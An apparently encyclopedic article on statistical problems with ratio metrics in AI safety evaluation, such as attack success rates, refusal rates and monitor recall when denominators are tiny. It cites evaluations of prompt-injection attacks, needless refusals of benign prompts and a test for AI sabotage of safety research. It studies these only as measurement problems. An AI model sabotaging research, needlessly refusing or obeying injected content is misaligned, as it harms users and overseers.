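# Ratio metrics with vanishing denominators in AI safety evaluation

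## Conditional rates in safety evaluation and how their denominators shrink

A ratio metric divides one measured quantity, the numerator, by another, the denominator. AI safety evaluation, the testing of AI systems for harmful or unwanted behaviour, relies largely on such metrics. For example, companies and researchers report the share of attacks that get past a language model's safeguards, or the share of a monitor's alarms that turn out to be right. A vanishing denominator is one that is either zero, which leaves the ratio undefined, or so small that one or two chance events determine the result. Developers compare models by these ratios and sometimes train models on them, so chance results in a few cases can affect both the comparisons and the training.

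Many safety figures are conditional rates, meaning fractions computed only over cases that meet some condition. These eligible cases form the denominator. Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests, refuses 190 and gives harmful answers to 4 of the remaining 10. The harm rate is 2% over all requests and 40% over non-refused requests. Both figures are correct, but if the grader reverses one judgment about whether an answer is harmful, the first changes by half a percentage point and the second by ten.

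### What the common rates divide by

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, that a judge (a person, rule or model) marks as achieved. Each goal counts once, however many attempts the attacker makes, so making more attempts can raise the numerator without changing the denominator. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a comparison in which one attack method sampled 392 responses per goal and sent the most promising one to the judge, while the other sampled only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time.

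The denominator of ASR also varies, even among benchmarks published within a few months of each other. *MMSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents (models that act through software tools) on instruction packages with hidden attacks, divides successful attacks by a fixed set of 108 cases. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) plants malicious content in Android apps and excludes every task in which the agent was too weak to reach that content, so only the "scorable" tasks remain in the denominator. *SkillHarm* (2026) reports both a plain ASR and one restricted to runs in which the agent engaged with the poisoned file.

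Some evaluations count only the tasks in which the agent reaches the planted content, because an agent that never opens the poisoned file has not resisted anything, and counting it as safe would reward incompetence. Others count all tasks, so "attack success rate" can refer to two different quantities. If an agent reaches the planted content in 10 of 100 tasks and obeys it in 6, its attack success rate is 6% of all tasks but 60% of the tasks in which it reached the content.

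Refusal rate is the share of a specified set of prompts that the model declines. The set must be specified because a model should refuse harmful prompts but not harmless ones. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long interactions with tool-using agents, therefore uses two rates, dividing correct refusals by the number of adversarial interactions and needless refusals by the number of benign ones.

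A small difference in denominators can make the rate for a subset higher than the rate for the whole. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese-language safety benchmark with a refusal rate calculated over all responses. A second rate counts only refusals labelled "safe" and excludes responses with disputed labels from the denominator. For the model MiniMax-M2.5, the first rate is 51.30% and the second is 52.24%. Safe refusals cannot outnumber all refusals, so the second rate is higher only because its denominator is smaller.

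### A monitor and 1,000 episodes

A monitor is a system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or actions and raises an alarm when it detects something wrong. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 episodes of an agent's work. The agent misbehaves in 20 of them, and the monitor raises 30 alarms, 15 of which are correct.

| | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| No alarm | 5 | 965 | 970 |
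| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 15/30 or 50%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags, 15/20 or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, 15/980 or about 1.5%. The base rate is the share of all cases that involve misbehaviour, 20/1,000 or 2%. Precision, recall and the false positive rate all have a numerator of 15, so they differ only because their denominators do.

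Now let one episode change its label, as happens when a second reviewer reads a transcript and disagrees with the first.

| What changes | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15/30 = 50.0% | 15/20 = 75.0% | 15/980 = 1.53% |
| A false alarm proves to be misbehaviour | 16/30 = 53.3% | 16/21 = 76.2% | 14/979 = 1.43% |
| A correct alarm proves to be harmless | 14/30 = 46.7% | 14/19 = 73.7% | 16/981 = 1.63% |
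| An unflagged "harmless" episode proves to be misbehaviour | 15/30 = 50.0% | 15/21 = 71.4% | 15/979 = 1.53% |
| A missed misbehaviour proves to be harmless | 15/30 = 50.0% | 15/19 = 78.9% | 15/981 = 1.53% |

Precision and recall shift by up to three or four percentage points, while the false positive rate shifts by at most a tenth of a point. With a tenth of the data (100 episodes and 2 misbehaviours), recall could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

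Judges make mistakes of this kind systematically, too. Write α for the true success rate of an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a judge reports will on average be

$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR and FPR are the judge's own true and false positive rates. In their example two systems are equally vulnerable, with α at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Its errors lean in different directions on the two systems, so it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. When α is close to zero, the first term disappears and nearly everything the judge reports is its own false positives.

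The base rate does similar damage to precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct, uses the standard formula, with π for the base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{recall}}{\pi\cdot\text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

Substituting the invented monitor's figures gives a precision of 50%, as expected. If misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer, at 0.2%, and the monitor's true and false positive rates stay the same, precision falls to about 9%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a real detector that raised about twelve false alerts for every true one even at a 2% base rate.

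### How a denominator becomes small

Sometimes the denominator is small because the testers wrote few items. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 harmful prompts by Chu and colleagues, which has ten prompts for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, so a model's success rate in one category can move only in steps of ten percentage points. They also checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's actual policy and found that answering would clearly violate it for one prompt, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. If only clear violations count as harmful, the denominator for that category is one.

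Even a large test can leave a conditional rate with a small or zero denominator if the behaviour is rare. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute placed four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in simulated research jobs and looked for sabotage of safety research. An automated grader flagged a small share of the transcripts, and every flagged transcript that human reviewers read was a false alarm. The lack of confirmed sabotage is good news about the models, but it leaves the grader's recall at zero divided by zero. The test therefore cannot show how often the grader would catch real sabotage.

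A model's behavior also removes cases from the denominator, and the effect differs between models. Two of the four models in the sabotage study often refused the research tasks outright, which left them few chances to sabotage the work covertly. Failed tasks can also drop out of the denominator. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports attack success only among tasks that the agent completed. For one pairing of agent software and model, the rate in one risk domain is 100%, but the agent completed only three tasks in that domain. The paper advises caution about such values.

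A model may also skip a step that the metric depends on. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. Mistral-7B used the tool on only 23 requests, and the judge rated all 23 resulting answers harmful. Its rate of harm after a tool call is 100%, the worst of the seven models, but harmful answers after a tool call make up only 7.8% of all its requests, the smallest share of any model.

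Neither number describes Mistral-7B well. On the 273 requests where it left the tool alone, it answered harmfully from memory 64.5% of the time, which brings its total to 67.2%, the third highest. Nawal and colleagues split the total accordingly:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no call}).$$

A benchmark that scores only what follows a tool call does not count harmful answers given without one. A model can then improve its score by fetching fewer pages and giving the same harmful answers without them.

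In the BLINDSPOT results, the weaker models have smaller denominators. The post-refusal failure rate is the share of initial refusals that ended with the agent carrying out the dangerous request after further pressure. Mistral Large 3 initially refused in only 20% of adversarial interactions and has a failure rate of 60%, while GPT-4o initially refused in 57% and has a rate of 27%. As a share of all adversarial interactions, these failures are 12% for Mistral Large 3 and 15% for GPT-4o, which reverses the order. Mistral Large 3 is still much less safe, because it usually complied without refusing first, and the post-refusal rate doesn't count those failures.

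Finally, a denominator that is a difference or a spread can vanish even when it is calculated from thousands of cases. A normalised score divides a result by a measured gap, effect or baseline rate. If attacks succeed 12% of the time against an unprotected model, 10% with an expensive safeguard and 11% with a cheap one, the cheap safeguard closes one point of a two-point gap, or 50%. If a rerun puts the expensive safeguard at 11.5%, the cheap one now closes 200% of the gap. At 12% the score is undefined, and at 12.5% it is minus 200%. Even with 4,000 attacks behind each rate, a rate can easily shift by half a point by chance. Dividing by a spread fails in the same way, because a score in units of standard deviation is undefined when every response in the group received the same mark.

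### When safety progress empties the denominator

Better safeguards make some of these problems worse by leaving fewer answers to grade. OpenAI tested its models on its own set of requests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At those rates, 1,000 requests would leave 410 answers to grade from Sol and 85 from Astra.

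The smaller group is also unlikely to be a representative sample of the larger one, since the requests that a stricter model still answers may well be the best disguised. As an invented example, suppose 205 of Sol's 410 answers were harmful, and 68 of Astra's 85 were. The share of answers that were harmful would rise from 50% to 80%, while the number of harmful answers would fall by two thirds. Anyone who saw only the conditional rate would conclude that Astra, the newer model, was more dangerous.

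When a rate is computed only over the requests a model answers, the size of its denominator can depend on details as slight as phrasing. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, examined how well monitors catch the harmful requests that a model would answer, which is arguably the recall that matters. Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of 647 requests in blunt wording and 340 of the same requests in indirect wording. Each answered request therefore counts for about eight percentage points of recall in the blunt set and a third of a point in the indirect set.

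### Small numerators are a different matter

A results table that prints only percentages shows 0% for both zero misbehaviours in 10,000 episodes and zero in 3, although the first result is far more informative. If episodes are independent, a model that misbehaves half the time still has a one in eight chance of a clean run of three. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand episodes has about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000 without misbehaving. Only the 0 of 3 result has a vanishing denominator, and interval methods such as the Wilson interval, which stays usable with few cases and at 0% or 100%, make the difference visible.

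The result of 0 of 10,000 still applies only to the settings that the testers sampled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

The same problem arises when a rate based on only a few events becomes the denominator of a ratio. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gave unsafe responses to 0.93% of 538 plain queries and to 11.68% of adversarially disguised queries, a ratio of 12.57. The 0.93% amounts to about five responses. With four, the ratio would be about 15.7, and with six, about 10.5, while the difference between the two rates would stay within 0.2 percentage points of the reported 10.75. Yang and colleagues advise caution with the ratios and treat the difference as the more direct summary.

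In the BLINDSPOT results, letting the simulated attacker adapt to the agent's replies raised unsafe completions from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 37% to 58% for Mistral Large 3. The ratios are 4.0 and 1.6, so Claude appears far more sensitive to adaptive attack, even though its rate rose by 3 percentage points and Mistral's rose by 21. If the percentages are rounded to whole numbers, Claude's actual ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 9.

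## Statistical theory of ratios with small denominators

If each of *n* independent eligible cases has the same probability *p* of turning out harmful, the observed share varies by chance from one test to the next. The typical size of that variation is the standard error,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 400 eligible cases and 25 points with four. Testers don't know the true rate, so they estimate the standard error from the observed rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this estimate is zero whenever all cases come out the same way. Four harmless answers out of four would then seem to leave no uncertainty, so the paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

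The effective *n* can also be smaller than the number of cases, because similar cases tend to give similar results. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018), a guide to analysing online experiments at Microsoft, gives the correction for clusters of equal size *m*. The variance (the square of the standard error) is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. For example, a benchmark with 20 attack templates in ten wordings each has 200 cases in clusters of ten. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large, and the 200 cases carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

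### When the number of eligible cases is random

Testers usually fix the number of runs, and the model's behaviour then determines how many of them are eligible. If each of 200 runs has a 2% chance of being eligible, the expected number of eligible runs is four, with a standard deviation of about two. The chance of getting none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%, and the chance of getting exactly one is 7.2%. So in about one evaluation in eleven, the conditional rate is either undefined or can only be 0% or 100%. If the evaluation code substitutes 0% for an undefined rate, a model with no eligible runs gets a perfect safety score despite the lack of evidence.

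Among evaluations with at least one eligible case, the variance of the rate is *p*(1 − *p*) times the average of 1/*n*. That average is larger than one divided by the average *n*, because falling from four cases to two adds 0.25 to 1/*n*, while rising from four to six subtracts only 0.08. In this example it is 0.33 instead of 0.25, so at a true rate of 50% the standard error is about 29 points instead of 25. This extra loss of precision is fairly modest, but four cases were already too few, and a tester who planned for four may by chance get one.

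Evaluators can use the same arithmetic before a test to work out how many runs they need. If 2% of runs are eligible, 342 runs bring the chance of an empty denominator below one in a thousand. On average, 5,000 runs produce 100 eligible cases, and with 100 cases the standard error at a rate of 50% is still five percentage points.

### The delta method and Cochran's rule

Other metrics, such as normalised scores, divide one noisy estimate, *Y*, by another, *X*. Write μ_Y and μ_X for the true values and *R* for their ratio. The delta method approximates the curved function *Y*/*X* by a flat one that touches it at the true values:

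$$\frac{Y}{X} - R \approx \frac{1}{\mu_X}(Y-\mu_Y) - \frac{\mu_Y}{\mu_X^2}(X-\mu_X).$$

The variance of the right-hand side is easy to calculate, and it serves as the variance of the ratio:

$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{Y}{X}\right) \approx \frac{1}{\mu_X^2}\left[\text{Var}(Y) - 2R\,\text{Cov}(Y,X) + R^2\,\text{Var}(X)\right].$$

If the true denominator halves and nothing else changes, the numerator's noise contributes four times as much to the variance of the ratio. The denominator's noise contributes sixteen times as much, because *R* also doubles. The gradient of a ratio also involves division by μ_X², so a model trained on a ratio can receive very large updates when the denominator is small.

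The flat approximation has no bias, but the ratio itself does. A denominator that is 10% too low raises the ratio by 11%, while one that is 10% too high lowers it by only 9%. The next term of the expansion gives the approximate bias,

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\mu_Y\,\text{Var}(X)}{\mu_X^3} - \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,X)}{\mu_X^2}.$$

When the two estimates are independent, the bias as a fraction of *R* is the square of the denominator's coefficient of variation (CV). The CV is the denominator's standard error divided by its true value. A CV of 0.1 makes the ratio about 1% too high on average, and a CV of 0.3 makes it about 9% too high. Deng and colleagues recommend correcting for this bias, but their algorithm adds the correction term instead of subtracting it.

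Mussa (1999), in *A New Bias-reducing Modification of the Finite Population Ratio Estimator*, credits the statistician William Cochran with a rule of thumb that the bias is small relative to the standard error when the denominator's CV is below 0.1. The proof is short, and Shalabh, in *Ratio and Product Methods of Estimation*, a set of lecture notes on sampling, goes through it. Call the estimated ratio *R̂*. Since *R̂* times *X* is just *Y*,

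$$\text{Cov}(\hat R, X) = E(\hat R X) - E(\hat R)\,\mu_X = \mu_Y - E(\hat R)\,\mu_X.$$

Dividing by −μ_X gives the bias, *E*(*R̂*) − *R* = −Cov(*R̂*, *X*)/μ_X. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard errors, so

$$\frac{|\text{bias}|}{\text{SE}(\hat R)} \le \frac{\text{SE}(X)}{\mu_X} = \text{CV}_X.$$

If the estimated denominator has a CV of 0.1, the bias is therefore at most a tenth of the standard error. This CV shrinks as the sample grows, even though the spread among individual cases does not.

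Conditional rates do not have this bias, because the expected number of harmful answers is proportional to the number of eligible cases, which makes the two terms in the bias formula cancel. A harm rate over four eligible cases is therefore unbiased, but its standard error is so large that the estimate is nearly useless.

Low bias doesn't guarantee accurate error bars either. Knottnerus and Scholtus (2019), in *On a new estimator for the variance of the ratio estimator*, drew samples of 4 to 14 units from eleven small populations, most of them from statistics textbooks. The bias of the ratio estimate stayed within 4%, but the standard formula usually underestimated its squared error. In the population whose denominator values varied most, the formula was more than 60% too low, which would make an error bar more than a third too short.

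### Why a ratio of two normal variables has no mean

The proof of Cochran's rule assumes that the estimated ratio has an expected value. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*, a guide for researchers in psychology and neuroscience, that the ratio has no expected value if its denominator is normally distributed.

Denominators near zero can leave a ratio without a mean. A normal distribution gives every narrow band near zero some probability, roughly in proportion to the band's width. Denominators between 0.001 and 0.01 are about ten times rarer than those between 0.01 and 0.1, but they make the ratio about ten times larger, so both bands add about the same amount to the average size of the ratio. Each further band, ten times closer to zero, adds as much again, so the sum is infinite. The same happens with negative denominators, and the two infinite sums don't cancel to a definite value, so the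 mean is undefined. The ratio has no finite variance either.

If the numerator and denominator are independent normal variables with true values of zero, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, and the average of a thousand independent ratios of this kind has the same distribution as a single one. When an evaluation is repeated many times, it is therefore better to average the numerators and denominators separately and then divide, though this only helps if the true denominator isn't zero.

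Measured success rates take discrete values, so a nonzero gap between two of them can't be arbitrarily small. But the gap can be exactly zero, which makes the ratio undefined. Dropping those runs or adding a small constant to every denominator gives a finite average, but its value depends on the cut-off or constant the analyst chose. These problems don't matter in practice when the denominator is ten standard errors away from zero.

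### Fieller's interval

The statistician E. C. Fieller found a way to get a confidence interval for a ratio without needing its mean or variance. His method tests each candidate value *r* in turn. If *r* is the true ratio, then *Y* − *rX* has a true value of zero, and because it involves no division, it has an ordinary normal distribution. The 95% confidence set contains every *r* for which

$$(Y - rX)^2 \le q^2\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2r\,\sigma_{XY} + r^2\sigma_X^2\right),$$

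where *q* is 1.96 in large samples, σ_Y and σ_X are the standard errors and σ_XY is the covariance. von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, set out what the solutions look like. When the denominator differs significantly from zero, they form an ordinary interval. Otherwise the set is unbounded. It then consists either of everything outside two limits or of every number there is.

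In the previous section's example of two safeguards, the cheap one lowers attack success by one point (*Y*) and the expensive one by two (*X*). With 4,000 attacks behind each rate, each has a standard error of about half a point. Both gaps use the same unprotected rate, so their errors are correlated, with σ_Y² = σ_X² = 0.5 and σ_XY = 0.25. Fieller's condition becomes

$$2.08r^2 - 2.08r - 0.92 \le 0,$$

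which holds for *r* between −0.33 and 1.33. The cheap safeguard might close 133% of the gap, or it might make attacks slightly easier.

With only 1,000 attacks behind each rate, the variances and the covariance are four times as large. The condition is now

$$-3.68r^2 + 3.68r - 6.68 \le 0,$$

and every value of *r* satisfies it. The table adds a case in which the expensive safeguard barely works and the cheap one works well.

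| Attacks per rate | Success with no, expensive, cheap safeguard | Share of gap closed | Delta-method interval | Fieller's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 12%, 10%, 11% | 50% | −10% to 110% | −33% to 133% |
| 1,000 | 12%, 10%, 11% | 50% | −70% to 170% | every value |
| 4,000 | 12%, 11%, 8% | 400% | −100% to 900% | below −840% or above 180% |

The set in the last row has two separate ranges because the expensive safeguard may help a little or harm a little. The cheap safeguard clearly works, cutting attack success by four points with a margin of error of about 1.4. If the expensive one helps, the cheap one is at least 1.8 times as effective. If it harms, the ratio is negative and large in magnitude. The data rule out only the values in between, including zero, which the delta-method interval wrongly keeps.

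An unbounded set therefore means that the data do not limit how large the ratio could be at the chosen confidence level. When the set contains every value, as with 1,000 attacks per rate, the testers have learned nothing about the ratio, though they may have learned something about each gap. They can report the two gaps separately, or collect more data until the denominator is clearly different from zero.

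Franz cites a result of Gleser and Hwang showing that the coverage of any method that always returns a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level, so switching to such a method is not a general solution. The true denominator may be so close to zero that the true ratio lies outside almost any finite interval, while the data look much the same as they would with a more moderate ratio. Reporting only the ratios whose Fieller sets are bounded does not solve the problem either. The sets that contain every value always include the true ratio and count towards the 95%, so coverage among the rest can be much lower.

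Deng and colleagues prefer the delta method for its simplicity, and in their simulations its intervals covered the true value between 93% and 95% of the time, about as often as Fieller's. But the denominator's CV in those simulations was never above about 0.22, so the simulations did not cover the range where the two methods disagree. Franz recommends the delta method only when the CV is below a third. He also recalculated the intervals for a published neuroscience ratio whose denominator was barely significant. The upper limit was 498 with Fieller's method and below 10 with every other method he tried.

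### Expected cost per success

Some metrics have a success rate in the denominator even though they don't look like rates. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposes expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. The reasoning is that an attacker who can retry freely cares more about the total cost than the success rate. In one cryptography challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In a harder network attack, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success.

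If each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*, and the relative error of its estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of successes. Irregular doesn't state how many runs its figures are based on. One success in 59 runs would also give a success rate of 1.7%, and a second success in those runs would have cut the estimate from about $225 to $112.

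If an evaluation records no successes, its estimated cost per success is infinite. Suppose the true success rate is 2%, each run costs $1 and the budget covers 100 runs. The true cost per success is $50, but about 13% of such evaluations record no successes, and another 27% record exactly one, which gives an estimate of $100. Because an infinite estimate has nonzero probability, the estimator's expected value is also infinite.

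For tasks that a model never solved, Irregular advises evaluators to state how much they spent, since failing after $10,000 means far more than failing after $2. If *n* independent runs all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. This bound implies a cost per success of at least a third of the total spent, or about $3,300 in the first case and 67 cents in the second. Evaluators with an open-ended budget could instead keep going until they have, say, ten successes. Total cost divided by ten is then an unbiased estimate of the cost per success, and its denominator can't be zero.

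### Ratio of sums and mean of ratios

A benchmark with several categories can combine their results in two ways. It can divide the total number of harmful answers by the total number of eligible cases (the ratio of sums), or it can calculate a rate for each category and average the rates (the mean of ratios).

| Category | Eligible cases | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100 | 10 | 10% |
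| Hacking | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Weapons | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Ratio of sums | 122 | 15 | 12.3% |
| Mean of ratios | | | 26.7% |

The ratio of sums is the chance that a randomly chosen eligible answer is harmful. The mean of ratios is the expected harm rate of a randomly chosen category. They differ whenever category size and harm rate are correlated, and here the smallest category has the highest rate.

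A single case can also move the mean of ratios much more than the ratio of sums. If a second judge rates the one harmful weapons answer harmless, the ratio of sums drops to 11.5% and the mean of ratios to 10.0%. If the judge instead rates the other weapons answer harmful as well, they rise to 13.1% and 43.3%. Estimated from the observed rates, the standard error is about 12 percentage points for the mean of ratios and 3 for the ratio of sums. The two weapons cases account for 93% of the variance of the mean of ratios.

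Deng and colleagues warn that analysts can make this choice without noticing, through the statistical software they use. Multi-level models, which many analysts use for clustered data, give every cluster the same weight and so estimate an effect on the mean of ratios. The equal weighting is harmless only if the effect is about the same in every cluster.

Averaging ratios can also accumulate bias when the denominators are noisy measurements. Mussa explains that if the ratios from *L* groups are all biased in the same direction, the bias of their total grows in proportion to *L*, while its standard error grows only with the square root of *L*. With 100 groups and a bias of one twentieth of a standard error in each, the total's bias is half its standard error. In Franz's simulations, which averaged the ratios of individual pairs of measurements, larger samples made the confidence intervals less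 accurate because the intervals narrowed around a biased value.

In survey sampling, Shalabh favours pooling the groups before dividing unless their ratios differ considerably. In safety evaluation, ratios often differ considerably between categories, and a rare category such as weapons may matter more than its share of the cases suggests. Benchmark designers can account for this by choosing category weights deliberately and testing enough cases in each category to support its weight.

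### Small groups at both ends of a ranking

The standard deviation of an average is the standard deviation of a single case divided by the square root of the number of cases. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, attributes this formula to the eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre and collects examples of people who ignored it. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural counties in the Midwest, South and West, and so are the counties with the highest rates. Both groups have small populations. A county of 100 people has one of the lowest rates in the country if it has no cancer deaths and one of the highest if it has a single death.

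Wainer and a colleague found the same pattern in the fifth-grade scores of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The 50 smallest schools included six of the 50 best and nine of the 50 worst, where one or two of each would be expected if size made no difference. Overall, the scores showed no apparent relation to size. Advocates of small schools had cited the large share of small schools among the best, and by 2001 the Gates Foundation had given about $1.7 billion to education projects, including support for small schools.

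A safety benchmark will behave the same way. Suppose 40 categories of harmful request all have a true attack success rate of 20%, but 20 of them have ten prompts each and the other 20 have 400 each. Nearly all the large categories will score between 16% and 24%. About two of the small ones will score 0%, and about two more will score 40% or higher. A ranking would therefore show small categories as both the safest and the most dangerous, although all 40 are equally vulnerable.

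Plotting each rate against its number of cases reveals the pattern, since the points spread out in a funnel towards the small groups. Shrinkage corrects for it by pulling each rate towards the overall average:

$$\text{shrunken rate} = w\cdot\text{observed rate} + (1-w)\cdot\text{average},\qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + p(1-p)/n},$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across categories and *p* is the average rate. If τ is five points and the average is 20%, *w* is about 0.14 for a category with ten prompts and 0.86 for one with 400. An observed 0% in ten prompts becomes about 17%, and an observed 40% becomes about 23%. The cost is that a small category with a real problem moves towards the average along with the rest, so shrinkage suits rankings better than it suits searches for the worst case.

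### Choosing the eligible cases

All of these formulas apply to a set of eligible cases that has already been chosen. With enough runs, a conditional rate converges whether or not its condition selects cases that matter. Running a hundred times as many requests would narrow the interval around Mistral-7B's rate of harm after a tool call, but the rate would still exclude the harmful answers the model gave from memory, without calling a tool.

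Comparing models is harder because each model's refusals define a different set of eligible requests. Testers can restrict the comparison to requests that both models answered, so that both are judged on the same set. But those requests may be unusual, and adding a third model changes the shared set and can change how the first two rank. More data would not settle which set is right, because that depends on how the rate will be used. A company that wants to know how much harm its users will encounter needs the rate over all requests, while an engineer testing a filter for answers that get past the model's refusals needs the rate over answered requests.

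## Simulation studies of error bars on few cases

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. Nobody can check this on a real benchmark because the true rate is unknown, so researchers use simulations. They choose a true rate, generate thousands of artificial test results from it, and compute an interval from each result. The method's coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the chosen rate.

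### Four intervals for a single rate

Suppose *k* of *n* eligible cases turn out harmful. Write *p̂* for the observed rate *k*/*n*, and *z* for 1.96. The usual 95% interval, known as the Wald interval or normal approximation, extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The Wilson interval tests every candidate rate in turn, as Fieller's interval does for ratios. It keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where each candidate supplies its own standard error. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

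$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more harmful cases would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_{\text{low}}^{\,i}(1-p_{\text{low}})^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_{\text{high}}^{\,i}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{n-i} = 0.025.$$

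When no case is harmful the lower limit is 0%, and when every case is harmful the upper limit is 100%.

The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which states how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the results to give a posterior. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, the posterior is a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

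$$p \sim \text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k).$$

The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior distribution. The uniform prior in effect adds one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary harmless case to the data.

| Method | 3 harmful of 3 | 0 harmful of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 44% to 100% | 0% to 11.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 29% to 100% | 0% to 11.6% |
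| Beta posterior | 40% to 99% | 0.1% to 11.2% |

The Wald interval has zero width in either case. For a model with three harmful answers out of three, the intervals from the other methods all include true rates below 50%. Their lower limits differ by up to 15 percentage points, but with 30 cases the methods give nearly the same results.

Statisticians call the previous section's upper bound for zero events, 3/*n*, the rule of three. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 0 of 30, the rule gives an upper limit of 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. Both are lower than the limits in the table because both put the whole 5% risk of error on one side. For 0 of 3, the rule gives 100% and the exact bound is 63%, so the rule is of little use with so few cases. By the same rule, a tester needs about 300 cases with no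 events to show that a rate is below 1%.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 datasets. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The failure is much worse with fewer items, partly because counts of 0 or *n* are more common. If all true rates are equally likely, so are all counts from 0 to *n*. With three items, half of the datasets are therefore 0 of 3 or 3 of 3. The Wald interval has no width at these counts and misses the true rate, so its coverage cannot exceed 50%. The same argument limits coverage to at most 82% for ten items and 94% for thirty. Counts next to the extremes also reduce coverage. One harmful case in 100 gives a Wald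 upper limit of about 3%, but in this simulation the true rate behind such a result is higher than that about a fifth of the time.

The bootstrap also did poorly. It repeatedly resamples the observed data with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates as the interval. Resampling three harmful answers always gives three harmful answers, so the bootstrap interval for 3 of 3 is also 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per dataset, so too few resamples doesn't explain the poor results.

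Wilson and Bayesian (Beta-posterior) intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every sample size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The main simulation favours the Bayesian method over the Wilson method, though, because it drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior. This guarantees that the Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage.

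Coverage can also be good on average but poor at particular rates. With three items and a true rate of 6%, the Wilson interval excludes the true rate whenever at least one answer is harmful, because its lower limit for 1 of 3 is 6.1%. This happens in 17% of tests. Only the Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, so its extra width may be worth accepting when a safety decision depends on the limit.

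### Is the usual method good enough?

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic, Miller (2024) recommends the normal approximation and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages. The recommendation applies to evaluations with many questions, and most of Miller's examples have thousands.

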